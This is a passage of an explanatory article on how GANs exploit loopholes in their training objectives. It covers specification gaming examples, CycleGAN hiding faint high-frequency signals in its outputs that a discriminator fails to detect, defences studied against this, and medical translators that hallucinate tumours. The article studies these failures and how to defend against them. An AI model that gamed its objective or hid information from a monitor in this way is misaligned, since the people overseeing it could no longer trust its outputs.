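# How generative adversarial networks exploit loopholes in their training objectives: the classic cases and what they share

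## How adversarial training works, and what it means to game an objective

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, sounds or other outputs. The discriminator receives a mix of real examples and the generator's outputs, and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training pushes the discriminator towards correct estimates and the generator towards outputs that the discriminator judges to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve until nobody can tell the counterfeit notes from genuine ones.

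The generator has no direct access to the real examples. It receives only a gradient, which specifies how each of its internal weights should change to raise the discriminator's estimate. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be an advantage, since training images are not copied directly into the generator's weights. This indirect access also means that any property of real images the discriminator ignores has no influence on the generator. GANs have repeatedly met their training objective while failing at the job their designers had in mind.

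### The objective and its ideal solution

The two networks share one formula, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real example, $z$ is the random input, $G(z)$ is the generator's output, $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its input is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many draws. The first term is high when $D$ is near 1 for real examples, and the second is high when $D$ is near 0 for generated ones. Only the second term, called the adversarial loss, depends on the generator.

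Training alternates between one or more updates to the discriminator, on a small batch of real and generated examples, and one update to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single discriminator update, the option that needs the least computation. Early in training, the generator's outputs are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ becomes almost flat and the generator gets hardly any gradient. They therefore recommended maximising $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which leads to the same end point and gives a much stronger gradient at the start.

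Now hold the generator fixed and look for the best possible discriminator. Write $p_{data}(x)$ for the probability of an image in the real data and $p_g(x)$ for its probability among the generator's outputs. For each image the discriminator should choose the number $y$ that maximises $p_{data}(x)\log y + p_g(x)\log(1-y)$, and a line of calculus gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

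So an image three times as common in the data as in the generator's output should get an estimate of 3/4, while one equally common in both should get 1/2, because it is equally likely to have come from either.

Putting this best discriminator back into the objective leaves a formula that depends on the generator alone, and it turns out to measure the distance between two probability distributions. The usual measure of that kind, the Kullback-Leibler divergence $KL(p\|q)$, is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$, and it changes if $p$ and $q$ trade places. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, it compares both distributions with a shared intermediate one, the midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

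$$JSD(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(p\|m) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(q\|m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they do not overlap at all. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with the best discriminator in place, the objective equals $-\log 4 + 2\,JSD(p_{data}, p_g)$. The objective therefore reaches its minimum of $-\log 4$, about $-1.39$, only when $p_g = p_{data}$, meaning that the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere.

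In theory, then, the objective has no loophole, but the proof relies on three assumptions that no real training run meets. First, it allows the discriminator to be any function, while a real one is a network of fixed size that responds only to the differences it can represent. Second, it uses the true distribution of the data, while a real run has a finite set of examples and so optimises only the empirical version of the ideal criterion, as *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) points out. Third, it lets the discriminator reach its optimum before every change to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this would take too much computation and, on finite data, would lead to overfitting, where a network memorises its examples.

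The ideal objective takes the maximum over all discriminators, so any weaker discriminator gives a value below that maximum. A generator trained against a weaker discriminator therefore minimises only a lower bound on the true distance. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out that minimising this bound is not guaranteed to reduce the distance itself. The generator's loss can fall while its outputs get no closer to the data or move further away.

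Alternating gradient descent also may not converge. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) gave an example in which one player adjusts $x$ to minimise $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to minimise $-xy$. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but gradient descent circles around it forever. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, later proved that, under assumptions they call mild, training converges to a local equilibrium if the two networks have separate learning rates. At a local equilibrium, neither network can improve its own objective by making a small change, but this does not guarantee that $p_g = p_{data}$.

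Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would guarantee only that the generator's output matches the target distribution. If the designer wanted something that the target distribution does not determine, the generator could reach the optimum and still fail to provide it.

### Translating images without pairs

Image translation is the clearest example of such a target. The task is to turn an image from one domain into the corresponding image in another, such as an aerial photograph into a street map. With matched pairs, the training signal is simple because each photograph comes with its correct map. But pairs are expensive to collect, and for some tasks, such as turning horses into zebras, they do not exist. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method designed to learn from two unmatched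 collections of images.

An adversarial loss alone only matches distributions, making the outputs as a whole resemble the target collection as a whole. Three photographs and three maps can be paired in six ways, only one of them entirely correct, but all six produce the same set of maps. A discriminator that receives only the maps therefore cannot distinguish between the pairings. Zhu and colleagues noted that, in general, infinitely many mappings induce the same output distribution.

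They therefore added a second translator running the other way. A generator $G$ turns images of domain $X$ into images of domain $Y$, and a generator $F$ turns $Y$ into $X$. Each has its own discriminator, $D_Y$ and $D_X$. The idea for tying them together came from language: a sentence translated from English into French and back again should come out as the original sentence. The cycle-consistency loss penalises the difference, pixel by pixel, between an image and what comes back after the round trip:

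$$L_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_x\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

The full objective is the sum

$$L_{GAN}(G, D_Y) + L_{GAN}(F, D_X) + \lambda L_{cyc}$$

with the weight $\lambda$ set to 10 in all their experiments. In practice they replaced the logarithms in the adversarial losses with squared errors, which made training more stable, and their discriminators judged overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels instead of whole images.

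Both parts mattered. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with a category label for every pixel, the full method labelled 58% of pixels correctly when it translated photographs into label maps. The cycle loss alone managed 10%. The adversarial loss alone reached 53%, even though the network had collapsed to producing the same label map for every photograph. Street scenes presumably resemble one another enough for a fixed guess (road below, buildings at the sides) to get half the pixels right. Accuracy averaged over categories shows the difference more clearly, at 22% for the full method and 11% for the adversarial loss alone.

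A translator that sends every photograph to the same map cannot recover the photographs afterwards, so the cycle loss discourages that kind of collapse. It does much less to ensure the *right* translation. In the example with three photographs, any of the six assignments passes the round trip perfectly as long as $F$ exactly reverses it. Zhu and colleagues encountered this problem when their translator from Monet's paintings to photographs often turned daytime scenes into sunsets. They noted that such a mapping may satisfy both losses equally well. Adding a penalty for altering images that already belong to the target domain helped preserve the colours. In the street scenes, the method sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, and they suspected that fixing this might require some labelled data.

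### Gaming and shortcuts

Exchanged labels that satisfy every term of the loss are an example of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is hard, so the arm flipped it over, which also raised the bottom face.

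Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to the description of the task rather than to the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. They count the training environment and assumptions nobody thought to write down as part of that description. They acknowledge that no objective test separates gaming from a welcome surprise, because the difference depends on what the designer wanted. Most of their examples, around 60 at the time, come from agents that learn by trial and error, but their definition isn't limited to such agents. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts from researchers, that the problem persists in today's large general-purpose models and that greater capability can make it worse.

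Shortcut learning is a related idea. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests, whose examples resemble the training data, but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

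Gaming can be found during training by comparing the result with the intention, whereas a shortcut shows up only when conditions change. The red block was already upside down during training. The star-and-moon network gave correct answers throughout training and failed only when the pictures changed. The two notions overlap, since Geirhos and colleagues also count the exploitation of loopholes in reward functions as shortcut learning. One of their examples is a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

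In a GAN both can happen at once, since the discriminator is itself a classifier. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network trained to discriminate learns any feature that suffices to separate the classes, without necessarily learning what a realistic example looks like. If texture is enough to separate real images from generated ones, the discriminator may rely on texture, and a generator that gets texture right and shape wrong will then have a low loss. Further training may correct the shapes if the discriminator has the capacity to learn shape. "Gaming" doesn't imply intent here, because gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.

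A GAN's losses are a poor guide to the quality of its outputs, so researchers rely on separate scores. Salimans and colleagues devised the Inception Score as an automatic substitute for human judgement of how recognisable and varied a set of generated images is. Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which, unlike the Inception Score, compares generated images with real ones. A lower FID is better.

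### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Image generation has largely moved on to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Adversarial losses survive in these newer systems, mostly to make them faster. Taking many steps for each picture is slow, so developers distil the model by training a copy to do the same work in a few steps, or in one. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes GAN objectives as widely used for this, commonly with a frozen copy of the original diffusion model as the body of the discriminator. Developers use these objectives to keep the images sharp. According to *NitroFusion2* (2026), they recover fidelity that images lose when the number of steps is low, and *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to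 video.

The adversarial loss is usually combined with other losses. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used it alone to train one-step versions of two Stable Diffusion models, and they report FIDs of 11.03 and 13.73, better than the multi-step originals. Their discriminator received image features through a fixed random mixing, and quality declined over long runs. They attribute the decline to the generator and discriminator adapting to each other around that one mixing, so they redraw it at intervals.

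Adversarial losses also help train decoders, the networks that turn a compressed code back into a picture or sound. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes an image version, VQ-GAN, in which the adversarial part keeps the code focused on structures that people notice. Researchers have also trained CycleGAN-type translators to convert one kind of medical scan into another.

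Audio codecs are standardly trained with a reconstruction loss and an adversarial one, and *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?* (2026) lists many speech and sound codecs that combine the two. *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026) describes the usual pair of discriminators, one for the periodic patterns of pitch and one for the frequency spectrum. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a speech system, keeps the discriminators but drops the usual generator loss. Its codec instead learns to match the discriminators' internal responses to real audio, which is similar to the feature matching that Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016 to stop a generator from overtraining on the current discriminator. The music model *Shao* (2026) needed a substantially stronger discriminator because its codec had become so expressive that a weak one no longer provided enough of a training signal.

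## CycleGAN hides the aerial photograph inside the map

CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss requires a generator to turn a map back into the right photograph, which is possible only if the map contains whatever was in the photograph. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found that most of this content was in pixel variations too faint for people to notice. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture or text.

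### The dots on the roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps for 500 passes through the training images (epochs). The generator $G$ turns photographs into maps, and the generator $F$ turns maps into photographs. They gave $G$ a photograph that was not in the training set, then gave the resulting map to $F$ to turn back into a photograph.

The reconstructed photograph was nearly identical to the original, which is what the cycle-consistency loss rewards, but it included details that weren't visible in the map. The original contained a white roof with a pattern of black dots. In the map, that roof was a plain grey area, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction in exactly the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph tested, and with models trained on other kinds of images.

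$F$ receives only the map. It could have learned that large roofs often have dark objects on them, but not where these particular dots were, so their positions had to be in the map. When Chu and colleagues zoomed in on areas that looked solid, they found a surprising amount of variation between pixels. They then applied adaptive histogram equalisation, a standard technique that stretches the contrast around each pixel, and fine texture appeared across regions of the generated map that look empty to the naked eye. They compared this with a real map from the training data, processed the same way, and concluded that the generated map contained an extra signal.

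This signal is high-frequency, meaning it changes from one pixel to the next. The features people look at in a map, such as streets and parks, are mostly low-frequency, with broad areas of uniform colour.

### What breaks the signal and what does not

To learn how the signal works, Chu and colleagues added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\|F(G(x)+z) - F(G(x))\|_1$$

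They varied the strength of the noise and its spatial correlation, which determines how far neighbouring pixels shift together, and averaged the result over 50 photographs. $V$ came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of about 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too small a change for a person to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise had very little effect, and $V$ dropped to its minimum once the correlation parameter reached 2. They concluded that most of the information about the photograph is in the faint high-frequency signal, and that the reconstruction is fairly insensitive to the content that people perceive as the map.

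Although random changes to the map wreck the reconstruction, changes that come from $G$ itself behave in an orderly way. Chu and colleagues edited a photograph by hand, painting a tree onto a grass field in one copy and a tree at a different spot in another copy. Write $\Delta'$ and $\Delta''$ for the changes that these edits caused in the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $F$ returned a photograph with both trees and no stray artefacts, which suggests that

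$$F(G(x)+\Delta'+\Delta'') \approx F(G(x)) + dF\,\Delta' + dF\,\Delta''$$

where $dF$ is the derivative of $F$ at the original map. They also scaled each change up and down and found that the reconstruction changed roughly in proportion. So the signal is at least partly a sum of faint patterns, with each detail contributing its own.

The change caused by one tree spread far beyond the tree's location in the image, although the tree still came back after the distant pixels were masked out. The patterns also don't transfer between maps. When $\Delta'$ was added to the map of a different place, $F$ did not necessarily produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts.

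### Any photograph from almost any map

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong output, or one the attacker chose. In the familiar cases, a change that nobody would notice makes a classifier mislabel an input it had labeled correctly. Chu and colleagues showed that $F$ is unusually vulnerable to such changes.

They picked a target photograph $x^*$ and an unrelated map $y_0$. Starting from $y_0$, they used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of the map, leaving the network alone, until $F$ produced the target:

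$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|F(y) - x^*\|$$

Chu and colleagues could add a faint signal to virtually any map so that it looked the same as before, yet $F$ turned it into the photograph they had chosen. Earlier researchers had mounted the same attack on variational autoencoders, another family of generative models, but had needed noticeable changes to the input. Chu and colleagues therefore recommended modifying the cycle-consistency loss in any serious application.

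The attack's objective and the part of the cycle-consistency loss that covers photographs, $\|F(G(x)) - x\|$, both measure how far $F$'s output is from a particular photograph. The attack uses gradient descent to search for a suitable map one image at a time, while CycleGAN's training adjusts $G$ so that it produces a suitable map in a single pass. Training $G$ thus amounts to training a generator of adversarial examples against $F$.

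In an ordinary attack, the target network is fixed, or its developers are trying to make it more robust. In CycleGAN, $F$ trains on the same cycle-consistency loss as $G$, and that loss is lower when the attack succeeds, so gradient descent makes $F$ more susceptible. Chu and colleagues found evidence of this when they repeated their attack at different stages of training. The change needed to produce a convincing result shrank as training continued. They describe $F$ as cooperating in the attack, which somewhat resembles collusion among trained agents.

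They did not study how this encoding develops, but a plausible explanation is that it starts by accident. An untrained generator's output is bound to contain some traces of its input. If one of these traces correlates with, say, a dark spot on a roof, the gradient for $F$ strengthens the weights that respond to it, and the gradient for $G$ makes the trace more consistent. Each change lowers the loss and makes the other more useful. The adversarial loss penalizes traces that the discriminator can detect, so only faint ones survive.

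### Why an honest round trip is impossible

A single map is compatible with a vast number of photographs, which differ in the colour of the roofs or the position of the trees. Chu and colleagues put this in terms of entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify one image from a collection. Write $H(X)$ for the entropy of the photographs and $H(Y)$ for that of the maps. A deterministic function cannot create information, so if $F$ recovers every photograph exactly, the generated maps must have at least as much entropy as the photographs:

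$$H(G(X)) \geq H(X)$$

If the generated maps match the real ones perfectly as a distribution, then

$$H(G(X)) = H(Y)$$

When photographs contain more information than maps, so that $H(X) > H(Y)$, both conditions cannot hold. CycleGAN's objective asks for both anyway.

If $F$ had access only to the visible streets and buildings, the best it could do for a grey rectangle would be to draw a typical roof, and the cycle-consistency loss would penalise every pixel where that roof differed from the real one. A hidden signal removes most of that penalty. It also makes the generated maps depart slightly from the distribution of real maps, which don't carry this texture, but the adversarial penalty is small because the discriminator fails to detect the departure. An ideal discriminator would detect it, so the loophole depends on the gap between the ideal discriminator of the theory and the network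 used in practice. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that the discriminator fails partly because, in unpaired training, it never receives a real map and a generated map of the same place, so it has to learn what distinguishes them across the whole variety of the domain.

It may seem odd that variations this small could hold a photograph. A rough upper bound, which is an original estimate and does not come from Chu and colleagues, shows that there is plenty of room. An image of 256 by 256 pixels with three colours has 196,608 colour values. Suppose that each value can take any of three adjacent levels without anyone noticing. Each then carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, and the total is

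$$256 \times 256 \times 3 \times \log_2 3 \approx 312{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

or about 39 kilobytes. The uncompressed photograph takes 197 kilobytes, but a JPEG of good quality at this size would usually fit into 39. The real signal presumably carries much less than the bound, because $F$ has to be able to read it and the discriminator must not pick it up. It also doesn't need to carry everything, since the visible map already gives the layout of the streets. (The estimate applies to a map saved in an ordinary image file. During training the map passes from $G$ to $F$ as unrounded numbers, which in principle leaves room for more.)

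### Does blocking the signal improve the translation?

Chu and colleagues hoped that a network prevented from hiding information might have to learn more meaningful correspondences. The experiments of Bashkirova and colleagues are the most direct test of this idea.

They worked mainly with frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, each paired with a label map that gives the category of every pixel, such as road, building or car. The networks trained without these pairings, but the researchers could use them afterwards to check the translations. In one frame, CycleGAN labelled a car as partly building and partly tree, yet reconstructed the car perfectly from that wrong label map.

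One of their two defences adds random noise to the translated image before the return trip:

$$L_{noisy} = \|F(G(x) + \Delta) - x\|_1$$

Here $\Delta$ is faint Gaussian noise, redrawn each time. A signal weaker than the noise no longer helps lower the loss, so training is less likely to produce one. Bashkirova and colleagues chose the lowest noise level at which the reconstructions lost details that a label map cannot contain, such as road texture.

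Their other defence is an extra "guess discriminator", which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and predicts which is the reconstruction. Comparing two images with the same content is meant to make traces of the hidden signal easier to find. It's not obvious why this should discourage hiding, because the hidden signal makes flawless reconstructions possible, and those would fool the guess discriminator best. The models with the guess discriminator also had much lower weights on the cycle-consistency loss than the plain CycleGAN (1.5 and 1 for the street scenes, against 10 and 10), which may account for part of the effect.

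Nobody can separate the hidden signal from the rest of a translated image, so Bashkirova and colleagues devised two indirect measures. For honesty, they replaced every colour in the generated label map by the closest colour that real label maps use. This wipes out small variations and leaves the visible labels intact. Then they compared the reconstruction error with and without this clean-up. With $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ for the clean-up, the gap is

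$$RH = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big( \|F(\lfloor G(x_i)\rfloor) - x_i\| - \|F(G(x_i)) - x_i\| \Big)$$

A gap near zero means the reconstruction relied on the visible labels, and a large gap means it relied on something the clean-up removed. To measure sensitivity, they added noise to the generated label map, as Chu and colleagues had done with street maps, and summed the squared change in the reconstruction over a range of noise strengths. Lower values are better on both measures.

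The comparison included two other translators. UNIT encodes images from both domains into one shared code, and MUNIT separates an image's content from its style. MUNIT normally has no explicit cycle-consistency loss, so they added one. As a benchmark for accuracy they used pix2pix, a translator that trains on matched pairs. These were the results for street scenes:

| Model | Accuracy of labels | Honesty gap | Sensitivity to noise |
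|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.226 | 27.4 | 447 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 0.240 | 9.2 | 94 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 0.237 | 11.4 | 213 |
| UNIT | 0.075 | 6.4 | 362 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 0.126 | 2.5 | 245 |
| pix2pix (matched pairs) | 0.404 | not measured | not measured |

The noise defence cut sensitivity by nearly 80% and the honesty gap by two thirds. Accuracy, averaged over the categories, rose only from 0.226 to 0.240, which is 8% of the distance to the supervised model. Some of that gain could be chance, since the accuracy figures come without any measure of spread. It also can't be credited to the noise alone, because the model with noise had lower cycle-consistency weights (5 and 3) as well. Bashkirova and colleagues mention that the plain CycleGAN translated unreliably when they lowered its weights in the same way, but they give no figures.

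These results give little support to the hope of Chu and colleagues. Blocking most of the signal left the label maps about as wrong as before. UNIT and MUNIT have the smallest honesty gaps in the table, though with a large spread, but also the least accurate labels, so an honest round trip evidently doesn't ensure a correct translation.

One of their examples helps to explain why. The training frames contained no truck painted white and green. Given such a truck, the model with the guess discriminator labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as building, then reconstructed a rough likeness of the truck from these labels. The information had travelled through the visible labels, but the labels were still wrong. The cycle-consistency loss does not constrain which visible code the generators use, for the same reason that it permits sunsets in place of daytime scenes, and removing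 the hidden channel does not change this.

The results for aerial photographs are cleaner because the plain CycleGAN and the one with noise had equal weights. Adding noise reduced the honesty gap from 21.8 to 12.3 and raised accuracy from 0.233 to 0.242, compared with 0.301 for the supervised model. Sensitivity fell only slightly, from 251 to 222. By these measures, the noise weakened the signal but did not eliminate it.

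More surprisingly, the plain CycleGAN was also sensitive to noise when the two domains contained equal information. Bashkirova and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset in which digital actors perform the same actions against the same background, under the same light and from the same viewpoint. Translating one actor into another is a one-to-one task, so the generators could solve it without hiding anything. The plain CycleGAN still had a sensitivity score of 6.5, which the noise defence reduced to 1.1. Translation error also fell by about a third, from 32.5 to 22.2, with equal weights in both models. This is the best evidence for what Chu and colleagues hoped for, and it makes sense that it comes from a one-to-one task. Generators that lose the hidden channel can still put all the information in the visible image, whereas in tasks where the image can't hold it all, the reconstruction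 gets worse and the labels gain little.

It also means that unequal entropy cannot fully explain hidden signals. Unequal entropy makes them necessary for a low loss, but they can appear without it, apparently because hiding a faint signal is an easier way to lower the loss than producing a good translation.

### Filters and wavelets

Since JPEG compression destroys the signal, an obvious defence is to build something like it into training. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) did this in *Focus on Content not Noise* for microscope images of cell nuclei. Experts take a long time to label nuclei by hand, so the researchers made artificial masks from random ellipses and trained CycleGAN to turn them into realistic images. The masks and images could then be used to train a network that finds nuclei.

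The plain CycleGAN often left nuclei out. In the worst example, the generated image contained a single visible nucleus, but translating it back recovered almost the entire mask with all its ellipses. A microscope image with few nuclei looks as real as one with many, so the discriminator does not penalize the generator for leaving some out. The generator hid information about the mask even though it was translating from the simpler domain to the richer one, where the image had ample room to show the mask visibly.

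Utz and colleagues inserted a filter based on the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses. The transform rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. The filter sets the coefficients of the highest 50% of frequencies to zero and converts the result back into an image. They filtered only the copy passed to the generator that reconstructs the original image. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered image, so the filter doesn't make the output blurry.

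With the filter, Utz and colleagues no longer observed hidden signals, and the mask reconstructed from each image agreed closely with the nuclei in it. But the image still differed from the original mask, much as with the street scenes. As a workaround, they discarded the original mask and paired each image with its reconstructed mask, which now described the image correctly.

They then trained a network on these pairs alone and tested it on real microscope images, counting a nucleus as found if the overlap between the predicted and true outlines covered at least three quarters of their combined area. On the more varied of their two datasets, the F1 score, which combines missed nuclei and false alarms into one figure, was 43% with the plain CycleGAN and 67% with the filter. For comparison, they also placed a network trained to remove image noise between the generators. This reached 62% but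 left some of the hidden signal. Adding noise removed the signal but made training unstable, with an average of 45% and a standard deviation of 36 points over three runs. On the more uniform dataset, the plain CycleGAN hid less and the filter's advantage was smaller, at 86% against 77%.

In photo editing, hiding fine detail causes a different problem, because users want that detail to stay visible. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) studied StarGAN, which edits facial attributes and also trains with a cycle-consistency loss. When StarGAN added glasses to a portrait, the wrinkles and moles disappeared, but almost all of them returned when it removed the glasses. If a user asked for some other edit to the altered portrait, the output tended to be the original face, as if the hidden signal outweighed the instruction.

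Gao and colleagues isolated the hidden signal by requesting an edit that changed nothing. The correct result of an edit is normally unknown, but here it was the input itself. The first output had lost detail in the hair and wrinkles. Passing it through the network again, still with no change requested, restored that detail. The difference between the two outputs gave them an image of the hidden information, which resembled the high-frequency part of the portrait.

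Several simple defences failed. Gao and colleagues tried flipping the image before the return trip, changing its colours, and rotating, shifting or rescaling it. The generator still hid information, presumably because a fine pattern survives these changes. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the images lost their rich detail and had the worst FID of all the variants, 6.06. Requiring the network to leave an image unchanged when no edit was requested, as some earlier systems did, also stopped it from making requested edits.

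Their solution, HifaFace, makes hiding unnecessary. It uses a wavelet transform to split an image, or the features inside a network, into one smooth component and three components that record differences between neighbouring pixels. HifaFace carries the three difference components directly from the early layers of the generator to the late ones, so the generator doesn't have to recreate wrinkles from scratch. An extra discriminator evaluates only the high-frequency part of the output, which penalises missing detail. HifaFace reached an FID of 4.04, compared with 5.22 without the wavelet connections and 5.34 without the extra discriminator. The full system could add glasses to an edited face without bringing the old face back.

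This works because the edited portrait should contain the wrinkles. In a street map, a direct connection for fine detail would add the dots on a roof, which don't belong there. When translating between domains with unequal information, either the extra information must be stored outside the visible image or the loss must no longer require its recovery.

### An extra channel, or half a cycle

Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's red, green and blue ones, where $G$ could store the extra information $F$ needs to restore the photograph. $G$ would then have no need to hide a signal in the three visible channels, and $F$ would have less need to amplify tiny differences. They left the idea for future work and reported no results. StegoGAN, a 2024 image-translation model for domains that do not correspond one to one, also handles unmatched information separately.

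A channel of this kind removes the pressure to hide information in the map, but it also weakens the cycle-consistency loss as a constraint on the map. If $G$ could copy the whole photograph into the fourth channel, the round trip would succeed whatever the visible map looked like. The channel would have to be narrow enough to hold roof colours but not street layouts, and the loss provides no way to set that limit.

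The alternative is to drop the term of the cycle-consistency loss that requires the model to reconstruct a photograph from its map. A map holds less information than a photograph, so its visible content isn't enough for that reconstruction. The term for the opposite round trip, from map to photograph and back, could stay, because a photograph can visibly contain everything in the map.

Bashkirova and colleagues tried a milder version, with a smaller weight on the reconstruction of the richer domain, and report that it substantially improved image quality. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the plain CycleGAN became unreliable at reduced weights, and they don't isolate the effect in their results. They did not test dropping the term altogether. There is reason to doubt that this would be enough, because in the nuclei example the round trip ran from mask to image to mask, which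 is the feasible direction, and the generator still hid the mask.

### Diffusion and flow translators that keep the loss

Some newer translators replace CycleGAN's generators with diffusion models or related methods but still train with a cycle-consistency loss. *CycleDiff* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains one diffusion model for each domain and connects them with a pair of translation networks. At every denoising step, the diffusion model estimates the clean image. The translation networks translate this estimate into the other domain and back, and the loss penalises the difference between the estimate and the result with a weight of 10, as in the original CycleGAN. The translation networks also train with an adversarial loss, so CycleDiff uses the same combination of losses that led CycleGAN to hide a signal.

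Zou and colleagues report FID and a similar measure of distance between image sets, the structural similarity between source and translation, and, for some tasks, accuracy against known answers. For example, when CycleDiff labels the parts of a face, its predicted regions overlap the correct ones by 31% on average, compared with 15% for CycleGAN. This accuracy is valuable evidence about the visible translation but not about hidden signals, since even a perfect label map could have a portrait hidden in its pixels. Zou and colleagues report no test for hidden signals. CycleDiff also translates images in a compressed code rather than in pixels, so it's hard to predict whether a hidden signal would survive into the finished picture.

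Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCycleFlow*, use a flow, in which a network $v$ specifies the direction in which an image should change at each moment between time 0 and time 1. Following the directions forward turns an aerial photograph into a map, and following them backward turns a map into a photograph. In the version with a single step, a photograph $x$ becomes the map $\hat{y}$, and the map becomes the reconstruction $\tilde{x}$:

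$$\hat{y} = x + v(x, 0), \qquad \tilde{x} = \hat{y} - v(\hat{y}, 1)$$

The loss penalises the difference between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$, which vanishes only if $v(\hat{y}, 1) = v(x, 0)$. The network must therefore predict, from the map, the entire pixel-by-pixel difference between the map and the photograph, including any dots on any roof, which is the same impossible requirement in a different form. The conflict is even sharper in the ideal continuous version, because a smooth flow can always be run backward to its starting point, so a map produced this way must somewhere contain everything that was in the photograph.

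Zhou and colleagues trained their system on image pairs that included aerial photographs and maps. It achieved an FID of 74.5 when turning photographs into maps, compared with 382.6 for the CycleGAN they trained themselves. They note in their review of earlier work that conventional cycle-consistent models may hide unmatched information. But they evaluated their system only with FID, the related distance that Zou and colleagues also used, and example images, all of which compare the look of the outputs with that of real maps. Neither paper reports how adding noise of three brightness levels to the map, or saving it as a JPEG, affects the photograph reconstructed from it.

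## Image translators that add or remove tumours

A translated medical scan can look convincing and still show a disease the patient does not have. An adversarial loss only matches distributions, so if tumours are more common in the target data than in the source data, a translator can lower the loss by adding tumours to scans of healthy brains. A hallucinated feature is an object or structure in a translated image that has no counterpart in the source image. The same loss can also make a translator erase real tumours.

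An MRI scanner can record several kinds of image of the same brain, such as T1-weighted images and FLAIR images, which suppress the signal from fluid. A translator could produce a kind of image that nobody recorded and spare the patient another scan. By 2018 researchers had tried to turn MRI into CT and CT into PET, and to stain tissue samples by computer instead of with dye. Many of them seemed to intend doctors to read the results.

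### Eleven mixtures of healthy and sick

To measure the danger, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained models to translate FLAIR images into T1 images and controlled the make-up of the training data. They used simulated brain scans from BRATS2013, a public collection that has both kinds of image for every slice, so each translation could be compared with the true T1 image. Half of their 1,700 slices showed a tumour. They built the training sets from 1,400 slices and kept 300 for testing, 53% of which showed a tumour.

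The researchers made 11 mixtures of T1 training data, with the share of tumour slices rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained three translators on each. The first was CycleGAN. The second was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the source scan together with a T1 image and estimates whether the two form a real pair. The third had no discriminator and trained only on the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between corresponding pixels in the output and the true T1 image.

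A small neural network, used in place of a doctor, classified each translated slice as healthy or tumorous, with 80% accuracy on the test set. The 300 test slices never changed, so if the translator were unbiased, the network should have classified the same share as tumorous at every mixture. Cohen and colleagues also measured the pixel error against the true T1 images, because adding or removing something large should raise it.

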